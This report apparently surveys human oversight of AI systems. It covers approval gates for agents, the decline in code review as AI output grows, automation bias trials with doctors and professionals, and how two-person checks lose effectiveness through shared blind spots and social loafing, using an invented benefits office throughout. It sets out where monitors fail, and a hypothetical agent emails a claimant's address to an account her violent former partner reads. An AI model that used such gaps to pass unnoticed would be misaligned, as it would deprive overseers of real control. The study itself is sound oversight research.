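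The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise in interruptions may not reflect closer monitoring, because users who have turned approvals off can object only by interrupting, whereas those who approve each action can refuse a request. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

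Agents can also stop and ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking could help with the two Maria Costas, but only if the agent notices that there are two. Like routing by uncertainty, it doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently.

### Code review as a bottleneck

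Software teams have long reviewed finished work. A developer submits a code change as a pull request, and colleagues can examine it before it becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. (The first author, Hao He, is a different person from the He cited for the planning experiment.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

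Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Reviewers had twice as much code to examine and examined it in less depth. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

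So the company kept up mainly by sending less work through careful human review. Among changes that got written comments, the slowest 10% took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

Common measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, which is evidence against a sudden rise in failures that people notice and undo.

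However, the revert rate is poor evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Like benefit appeals, reverts miss errors nobody notices, such as some security flaws, and they are little help in judging whether the code will be hard to maintain. The number of failures can also rise while the percentage stays stable. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, though total output rose faster.

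Even if quality did hold steady, the reason is unclear. AI may have helped developers write better code, automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human comments may never have prevented many reverts. He et al. checked whether developers opened more bug fixes soon after merging AI-authored changes. They found no excess after accounting for how busy those developers were, but they couldn't link fixes to the code that needed them.

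This was one company with generous AI budgets, but open-source projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate dropped below 30% for contributors who ran many agents, but it had been only about 50% for them in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents don't explain the whole gap.

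Reviewing only the finished work also misses what the agent did along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it. A caseworker who checks the final records can confirm that every address is right without learning that the agent emailed the wrong person.

### Harm between the gates

The case for fewer gates is that a reviewer gives each request more attention. But if the rule for choosing which requests to review is poor, harmful ones may never reach the reviewer.

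Suppose six of the office's 300 emails would go to accounts that someone else reads. One of these accounts belongs to a woman who once shared it with a violent partner she has since left. The agent enters her home address correctly and sends the confirmation as the office asked, and her former partner learns where she lives.

If the caseworker reviews all 600 actions and performs like Anthropic's testers, she catches 17% of the harmful emails among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the six harmful emails are spread evenly, she catches about 6% of them on average. If a rule instead sends her only 40 suspicious emails, she catches 17% of the harmful ones among them. The selective gate therefore catches more harmful emails overall if the rule flags more than about 35% of them, or at least three of the six.

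This comparison is rough because the testers were judging computer commands, but it suggests that a selective gate can miss some harmful actions entirely and still prevent more harm than constant approval. But at a detection rate of 17%, even if a rule selected five of the six emails for review, the caseworker would stop fewer than one on average. If a better display raised detection to the office's usual 60%, the caseworker would stop three, and the sixth email would still go out without anyone seeing it.

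Harm can also result from several actions that each look safe. A gate might let the agent change addresses freely because the office can restore them. But if another program prints payment letters every night from the current records, a wrong address can send a claimant's private details to a stranger by morning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen for this kind of problem, which links each request to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined effect.

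The office could reduce this risk by having the agent work on a copy of the records that no other program reads. The caseworker would approve the matching rule at the start, then review the address changes and emails as one batch before any changes were applied or emails sent. For tasks too large to review in full, she could check the actions the rule selects and a random sample of the rest.

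## Making a single reviewer effective

Once a doubtful claim reaches a caseworker, she still has to notice any mistake and correct it. If the AI refused a claim because the software misread an income of €950 as €9,500, she needs the original payslip to see the error. She has to know the income rules, and it helps to know which payslips the software tends to misread. She also needs a few minutes to check, permission to reverse the refusal, and a reason to make the effort.

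### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risks as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risks only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means | How a caseworker in the invented office could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | She can record an objection, but the refusal letter goes out anyway |
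| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and about what she could do | She sees the AI's summary but not the payslip |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it through | After 150 similar claims, her attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Her manager rewards her for closing claims quickly |

These conditions are matters of degree, and one problem can weaken several of them. An exhausted caseworker notices less and finds it harder to stay focused. Severe time pressure can remove her power to act, if the option to override disappears before she can use it.

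On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. Therefore, if an office gives a caseworker one minute per claim and hides the payslips from her, it can't fairly blame her for the errors she confirms, even if her name is on the decision.

Intentions can be a problem even among conscientious staff. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's shortlist. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. The four conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument, so a designer can use them to find what a check is missing, but not to predict how many more errors a reviewer would catch if it were added.

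### Oversight as a job

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what would keep people willing to do this work. They ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to focus on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed. One participant who set out to save students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience than the rest.

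Faas and colleagues combined these reactions with a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They used the combination to list 12 things to consider when designing a reviewer's screen. For example, the screen could show how certain the AI is on each type of exercise, gather the borderline cases in one place, or let reviewers share odd answers with colleagues.

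The two accounts largely agree, and Faas and colleagues match their considerations to the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues also list motivation and job design as helpful, but the workshops add detail about what makes the work tedious. The accounts differ on the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues want reviewers to be able to overwrite or undo a decision. Two workshop groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject choice for each answer, and some participants gave up direct corrections because these drew them back into grading. That may suit exam marks, which can wait for a second run of the AI, but a benefits office needs a reviewer who can reverse a particular refusal, and a record that she looked at it.

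The workshops collected experiences and ideas but did not count the errors people caught. Participants most disliked working out each case for themselves, but doing so protects a reviewer from anchoring on the AI's answer. The office shouldn't drop this step just because staff find it dull. It could instead ask for a full independent judgement on fewer claims, chosen so that the effort seems worthwhile.

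### When people improve on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on how people perform with AI advice. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

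Whether combining a person with an AI helped depended on which was better alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%.

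Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If they are right, a reviewer needs to know the task to judge the AI's answers as well as to reach her own, and an office can't make up for a lack of that knowledge with a better screen. But this hypothesis comes from comparing experiments whose tasks also differed in other ways.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does, people and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better, though this gain could be chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving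 the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the analysis mostly covers ordinary review and provides little evidence about other ways to divide the work.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, found larger gains when people and the AI handled different sub-tasks, and smaller gains for crowdworkers than for other participants. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues on patient-care decisions, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), fits the general pattern. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

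### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Average performance doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that isolated the effect of AI errors. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

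The doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given errors in half their cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared. For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap across all six cases was 18.3 points.

All of these doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were also free to ignore the AI and had more than 12 minutes per case, twice what the invented office allows for a claim, but even with their training, this was not enough to protect them.

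Specialists reading images did better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those, or one in ten, pathologists adopted its wrong answer when they would have been right on their own. The rate would be higher if it counted only the AI's errors on readings that the pathologists would have got right by themselves. The two trials also differ in task, expertise and frequency of errors, so comparing them can't show which of these differences protected the pathologists.

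### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Some errors show up only across many decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct biased recommendations in hiring and lending. They recruited 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

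The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the AI's grade. The researchers also told the generic AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

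The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet even when the AI's recommendations clearly favoured one applicant, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion. A manager who saw so much disagreement might conclude that staff were judging independently, although the AI had changed which groups they favoured.

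The participants could see the bias and reject the recommendation, but their pay depended on the applicant's performance rather than on fairness. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they seem to have lacked an intention that fitted the task of preventing discrimination. They also asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The choices were artificial, since few employers hire on speed at addition, but the interviews suggest that conflicting duties would matter in a real office too.

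### What a remedy has to achieve

Making caseworkers more suspicious of the AI can help them detect more of its errors, but it can also make them reject good advice. When the invented office reviews all 10,000 claims, each extra percentage point of detection corrects five more errors, while each extra point of wrong overrides turns 95 correct decisions into errors. Raising detection from 60% to 80% would correct 100 more errors, but a rise in wrong overrides from 2% to just over 3% would cancel that gain.

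A reviewer can be more suspicious when routing sends them only the least certain claims. Among the 2,000 least certain claims, 350 of which contain errors, the same rise in detection would be worthwhile as long as wrong overrides stayed below about 6%.

A remedy therefore has to help the reviewer tell wrong outputs from right ones. An image of the payslip beside the extracted income does this by letting her compare the two. A banner warning that the AI makes mistakes looks the same on every claim, so it gives her no reason to doubt one more than another.

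None of the remedies discussed below has clear trial evidence that it reduces reliance on wrong advice without also reducing the use of good advice. Accuracy ratings for individual cases come closest, because a randomised trial found a net benefit. There are good reasons to give reviewers direct access to the evidence, but the results depend on how they interpret it.

### Explanations

Explanations might help a reviewer find flaws in the AI's reasoning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone, but that doesn't show that explanations help people resist errors. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that persuades people to follow the AI more often will also raise their scores.

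Results are less encouraging when the AI's advice is wrong. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The hiring and lending professionals saw exactly how gender affected the AI's grade, but the biased grades still influenced them.

Citations might work better, because a reviewer can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answers with sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

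To separate good reliance from bad, the researchers looked at cases where the AI's advice could change the result. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if they thought no source supported it and 77% if they thought at least one did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought no source supported the AI's answer and 35% if they thought at least one did.

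Apparent support was a useful signal overall. When at least one source appeared to support the answer, doctors made 93 good changes of mind and 15 bad ones. But this was also when they most often gave up a correct answer. The figure of 35% rests on only 23 decisions, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to see good or bad citations. Some may also have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

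This is a reason for the invented office to show the caseworker the original payslip rather than a paragraph about why the income is too high. A genuine payslip from the wrong month could still appear to support a wrong refusal, so the caseworker has to check that it is the right document and that the figure matches.

### Confidence ratings

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence either. But a confidence score comes from the same system that may have made the mistake, and a rating from another source can add information.

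*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a rating. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

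This average combines sound and flawed cases, so it can't show whether the doctors made less use of good advice. If the rating had raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 4.8 on the sound ones, the trial would still have shown a gain of 7.6 points, because half its cases were flawed. In the invented office, where the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, the same two effects would lower the average score by about 3.6 points. The actual effects may be much better, but the office should measure them before buying such a system.

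The traffic light is in effect an automated check whose result goes to the doctor. It works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect a deliberate error more easily than a mistake they would also make, such as misreading the same blurred digit. The trial also tested the rating and the benchmark figure together, so it can't separate their effects.

Sterz and colleagues mention another way of showing uncertainty. The AI offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and the person may pick only from that set. This has improved accuracy on some tasks with many possible answers. A benefits claim has only two, so a caseworker shown both would learn only that the AI is unsure.

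### Training on known failures

General training on AI did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from its errors. It is unclear whether the training helped at all, because every doctor in that trial had received it. Sterz and colleagues recommend more specific training, in which reviewers practise on errors the system makes, and cite research suggesting that this helps people recognise such errors later. They acknowledge that the benefits of training have been inconsistent, as they were in Skitka's second experiment.

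Training can also target the reviewer's own prejudices. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment on hiring with biased AI recommendations. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is designed to detect unconscious bias. This effect is modest, and a test taken just before the task may not reduce bias for long.

The invented office could have new caseworkers practise on old claims with known correct outcomes, and tell them after each one whether they were right. The set should include misread payslips, but also many odd-looking claims that the AI decided correctly, because caseworkers who saw only errors would learn to override the AI. Feedback should continue after training, as the hiring and lending professionals requested. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025)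 also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Accountability

People who expect to have to justify their decisions may examine the evidence more carefully. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

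A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had a clearer result. Students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So it matters what reviewers are accountable for. If caseworkers must explain long queues rather than wrong decisions, they have a reason to approve cases quickly without opening the payslip.

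Accountability can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after overriding the AI may accept an output because they doubt they could defend changing it. This reporting requirement might reduce wrong overrides, but it would also leave some of the AI's errors uncorrected. The office should therefore hold caseworkers accountable for the errors they approve as well as those they introduce.

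### Limits on workload

More time should help a caseworker tell good advice from bad, because she can open the documents and, as the pathology study suggested, may anchor less on the AI's answer. But the doctors in Pakistan had time and still made errors, so extra time helps only if the reviewer spends it on independent evidence.

They also reduce the number of cases a team can review. If caseworkers in the invented office take eight minutes per claim instead of six, 200 hours will cover 1,500 claims instead of 2,000. With errors spread evenly among the routed claims, the detection rate would have to rise from 60% to about 77% to keep the number of wrong decisions at 323. A smaller rise would be enough if the office stopped reviewing the claims the AI was least likely to get wrong.

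Limiting consecutive reviews may take fewer resources than allowing more time for each. Some workshop groups designed screens that reminded reviewers to take a break or to stop after a set time. The groups did not test whether the reminders helped people catch more errors, but the reminders address the loss of attention that Sterz and colleagues describe.

### Reasons for agreeing

Requiring a reason for approvals as well as overrides would remove the advantage of a one-click approval. It would also take a lot of time, because most decisions are approvals. If the caseworkers reviewed all 10,000 claims and spent 30 seconds justifying each of their 9,510 approvals, they would need about 79 extra hours a month. If they reviewed only the 2,000 routed claims, they would need about 15.

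Written reasons can also become a formality, for example when caseworkers paste "income too high" into every refusal. The form could instead ask for a fact from the file, such as which document shows the income, as with the first answers in judge-first review. If the caseworker had to enter that fact before either agreeing or overriding, both would take the same effort.

A caseworker who has to name the document will have opened it, but the dermatology experiment suggests she can still misread it in the same way as the AI. Chanda and colleagues made doctors assess the AI's sources every time. Doctors still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the assessment, so the assessment may have prevented other errors.

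## Adding a second reviewer

A caseworker who misreads a payslip in the same way as the AI will confirm a wrong refusal. A colleague checking the same claim might read the payslip correctly. Hospitals, airlines and power stations use two-person checks for this reason, and EU law requires one for some biometric matches. How much the colleague adds depends partly on whose decision stands when the two disagree, whether they miss different errors, and whether each still works as hard as they would alone.

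### Two people and two rules

In the invented office, one caseworker who reviews all 10,000 claims catches 300 of the AI's 500 errors but makes 190 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 390 wrong claims. Suppose a second caseworker with the same rates also reviews every claim, that neither knows the other's answer, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

If either caseworker can override the AI, an error remains only when both miss it. Each misses 40% of the errors, so both miss 16%, and the pair catches 420. But either caseworker can also wrongly override a correct output, and the pair does this to 376 of them. If the office instead changes an output only when both caseworkers choose to override it, they catch just 36% of the errors but almost never change a correct output.

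| Who can change the AI's answer | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Either of two caseworkers | 420 | 376 | 456 |
| Two caseworkers who agree | 180 | 4 | 324 |

One caseworker's result lies exactly halfway between the results of the two rules for a pair. If each reviewer has detection rate *d* and wrong-override rate *w*, letting either person override catches an extra *d*(1 − *d*) of the AI's errors and spoils an extra *w*(1 − *w*) of its correct outputs, compared with one caseworker. Requiring agreement lowers both shares by those same amounts. So if adding a second independent reviewer makes the results worse under one rule, it makes them better under the other.

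Suppose the AI has probability *p* of being wrong on a claim. Letting either caseworker override it leaves fewer expected errors than requiring both to agree when *p* × *d*(1 − *d*) is larger than (1 − *p*) × *w*(1 − *w*). In the invented office, this is true when *p* is above about 7.6%. When caseworkers review everything, the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, so requiring agreement is better. Among the 2,000 least certain claims, the AI is wrong on 17.5%. Letting either caseworker override would leave 271 of these claims wrong, compared with 323 for one caseworker and 375 if both had to agree. An office that starts routing its claims should therefore reconsider its rule for disagreements.

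Counting errors again ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose the AI refuses half of all claims and its 500 errors are evenly split between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. One caseworker reviewing everything leaves 195 of each. With a second caseworker, the office could let either one change a refusal to a payment but require both to agree before changing a payment to a refusal. That would leave 42 wrongful refusals and 348 wrongful payments at the end of the month. The total is still 390, but far fewer people wrongly lose their money.

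The rules also differ in how much time they take. If both caseworkers must agree to a change, the second only needs to review the 490 claims that the first wants to change, which takes 49 hours. If either can override, the second has to review the 9,510 claims that the first left alone, which takes 951 hours. But a caseworker who receives only disputed claims knows that her colleague objected to each of them, so she no longer judges independently. The office could hide which claims are disputed by mixing in some that the first caseworker approved.

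### Errors that both people miss

Two caseworkers rarely make unrelated mistakes, because they read the same documents and attend the same training. A shared blind spot is an AI error that several reviewers miss for the same reason. For example, a genuine payslip from the wrong employer may look right to everyone who opens the claimant's file.

Suppose that 150 of the AI's 500 errors are shared blind spots that no caseworker catches. If each caseworker still catches 60% of all errors, they must catch six in seven of the other 350. If either can override the AI, the pair catches 343 errors. The second caseworker catches 43 errors that the first missed, instead of 120, but wrongly changes as many correct outputs as before. The month therefore ends with 533 wrong claims, more than the 500 the AI would have left on its own.

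Shared blind spots have the opposite effect when both caseworkers must agree. People who miss the same errors also catch the same errors, so the pair agrees on 257 errors instead of 180, and only 247 claims end up wrong. More claims would end up wrong if the caseworkers also made the same wrong overrides, for example because an unusual but genuine payslip looks forged to both.

Adding a second person can also lead to social loafing, where people put less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. If this makes each caseworker catch 25% fewer errors, each catches 225 instead of 300. With the same blind spots, a pair in which either can override then catches about 305 errors, five more than one person working alone, but takes twice the review hours. If both must agree, the pair catches only about 145.

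People who share a task may loaf even if they aren't lazy. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a theory that people work hard on such tasks only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect a result they value. One diligent person can often check an automated system completely, so a colleague's effort seems to make no difference. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), loafing is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, the task seems unimportant, the partner performs well and both people do the same work. The second review of a routine benefit claim could easily meet all of these conditions.

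In 2004, Scott Sagan used this idea to argue that adding guards at nuclear facilities might make them less secure. In engineering, two independent parts that each fail one time in ten fail together only one time in 100. But people know about each other, so their failures aren't independent. As Cymek and colleagues summarise his calculation, if each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three do better than one person but larger teams do worse.

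The invented office shows how this can happen. Suppose a caseworker alone catches 60% of errors, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. If any one of them can override, two people together catch 70% of errors, three catch 66% and four catch 48%. Each new person adds a review but makes everyone else's less effective. The result depends on how much each person's rate drops, which only experiments can establish.

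### Pairs at the flight simulator

Skitka's second experiment was an early test. It used the same kind of simulator and imperfect aid as her comparison of people with and without automation. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Over four trials, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six false directives.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false directives, with no significant difference between pairs and single students on either measure. Two people watching independently, each missing 1.85 events on average, would both miss the same event only about 0.6 times in six, so the pairs evidently did not work as independent monitors.

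But the design gave the second person little chance to help. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a red gauge had to tell the pilot and be believed. The co-pilot also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second caseworker who can reverse a refusal herself might do better. The experiment didn't record how often each person looked at the gauges, so loafing, distraction and poor communication could all explain the result.

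Training had more effect than adding a second person. Students taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59 false directives on average, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify every directive and 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. Training did not reduce omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference. A related NASA experiment also found automation bias in crews of professional pilots, but it did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

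### Effort in front of a partner

Two experiments by researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, published in 2007 and 2013, found that people checked an automated system less often when they believed a crewmate was checking it too. But the experiments did not compare a pair's combined work with one person's. People working alone checked almost everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

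Cymek and colleagues made that comparison with 36 participants, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant control room. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored a system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed an action. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two pieces of raw data, and they had only a few seconds to start. The system never made a mistake during the 144 monitoring trials, although participants believed it could.

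Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner and learned that both would do the monitoring task and that only the team's result would count. Partners sat on either side of a partition and could not talk. Participants who worked alone fully checked 112.28 trials on average, compared with 84.56 for those with a partner. Over the 48 minutes, checking increased slightly among people working alone and decreased slightly among those with partners.

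In the pairs, at least one person checked 125 trials, compared with 112.28 for people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real gain of 13 trials.

A better reading is that the pairs delivered about half the expected benefit. Two people who each checked as often as those working alone, and chose their trials independently, would have covered about 137 trials, 25 more than one person. The actual gain was about 13. Participants with and without partners reported similar motivation, so an office could not detect the loss by asking its staff whether they were trying.

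Two later experiments by Cymek also measured missed failures and tested a remedy. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants worked alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner learned that only the team's performance would count. They checked less and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. The other participants with a partner expected individual feedback after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than single participants.

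For the invented office, this means recording each caseworker's own answer and telling her later how accurate it was. A shared signature would have the opposite effect, because nobody could tell who missed the error. But participants expected feedback only once, at the end of a laboratory session. Caseworkers might stop worrying about feedback after several months, especially if it has no consequences.

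### Checking after someone else

Many two-person checks happen in sequence, so the second person knows that someone has already looked. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When people in the second position saw that the first checker made almost no mistakes, they inspected the products less often over time. As a result, they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole inspection alone.

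This puts the second checker in much the same position as someone reviewing an accurate AI, who rarely finds anything to correct. If the first caseworker is experienced and makes few mistakes, her colleague could therefore become less careful.

*Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others saw red marks where they believed a robot arm had already found defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark.

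People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.3. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, so the evidence is modest. The students had just seen the robot mark 72 defects without a miss, so the result may reflect ordinary automation bias as much as loafing in a team.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each image they uncovered, and both said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked at the defects without paying enough attention to notice them. If they are right, an office can detect loafing only by checking whether caseworkers catch errors, not by tracking how long they spend on a claim or which documents they open.

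### Separate checks and joint checks

If knowing the first reviewer's answer makes the second less careful, keeping the answers separate should help. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, with 198 people working in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs that checked independently were more accurate than pairs that checked together.

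Participants were also more accurate when matching information than when analysing and combining it. In the benefits office, comparing an extracted income with the payslip is a matching task, while deciding whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment requires analysis. Interruptions had no detectable effect. The experiment compared two ways of using a pair, so it doesn't show whether either would have done better than one person.

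Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), pairs of nurses in a simulation found more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a later trial in which paired nurses checked independently of each other. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines that contained deliberate errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Pairs caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single nurses.

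Two independent nurses who each caught 66.3% would together have caught about 89%. The second nurse added about half of the predicted gain, much like the second person in the chemical plant experiment. The tasks and participants had little in common, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but in both cases the usual calculation for two independent people greatly overestimated the gain.

Experience made a large difference to whether a second nurse helped. Among nurses with at least five years of clinical experience, detection rose from 63.2% with one nurse to 82.5% with two, close to the 86% expected if their misses were independent. Among those with less experience, detection was 73.0% with one nurse and 67.0% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. They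 may have expected their partner to find whatever they missed, but the trial can't show whether this was the reason.

Assigning two new caseworkers to a difficult claim may therefore add less than giving one new caseworker full responsibility for it. The comparison between experience levels was a secondary analysis, so an office should treat it as a reason to test its own staff. In the trial, an independent double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

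Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses treating children in hospital. The nurses almost always carried out the required double check, but they rarely worked independently. In many checks, one nurse had already given the other information that suggested the answer. These "primed" checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 medicines given.

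A record of two signatures shows little about how well a check was done. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review, makes the same point and lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff don't follow the procedure. Similar pressures could lead a caseworker to ask a colleague across the room, "This one's a refusal, can you confirm?"

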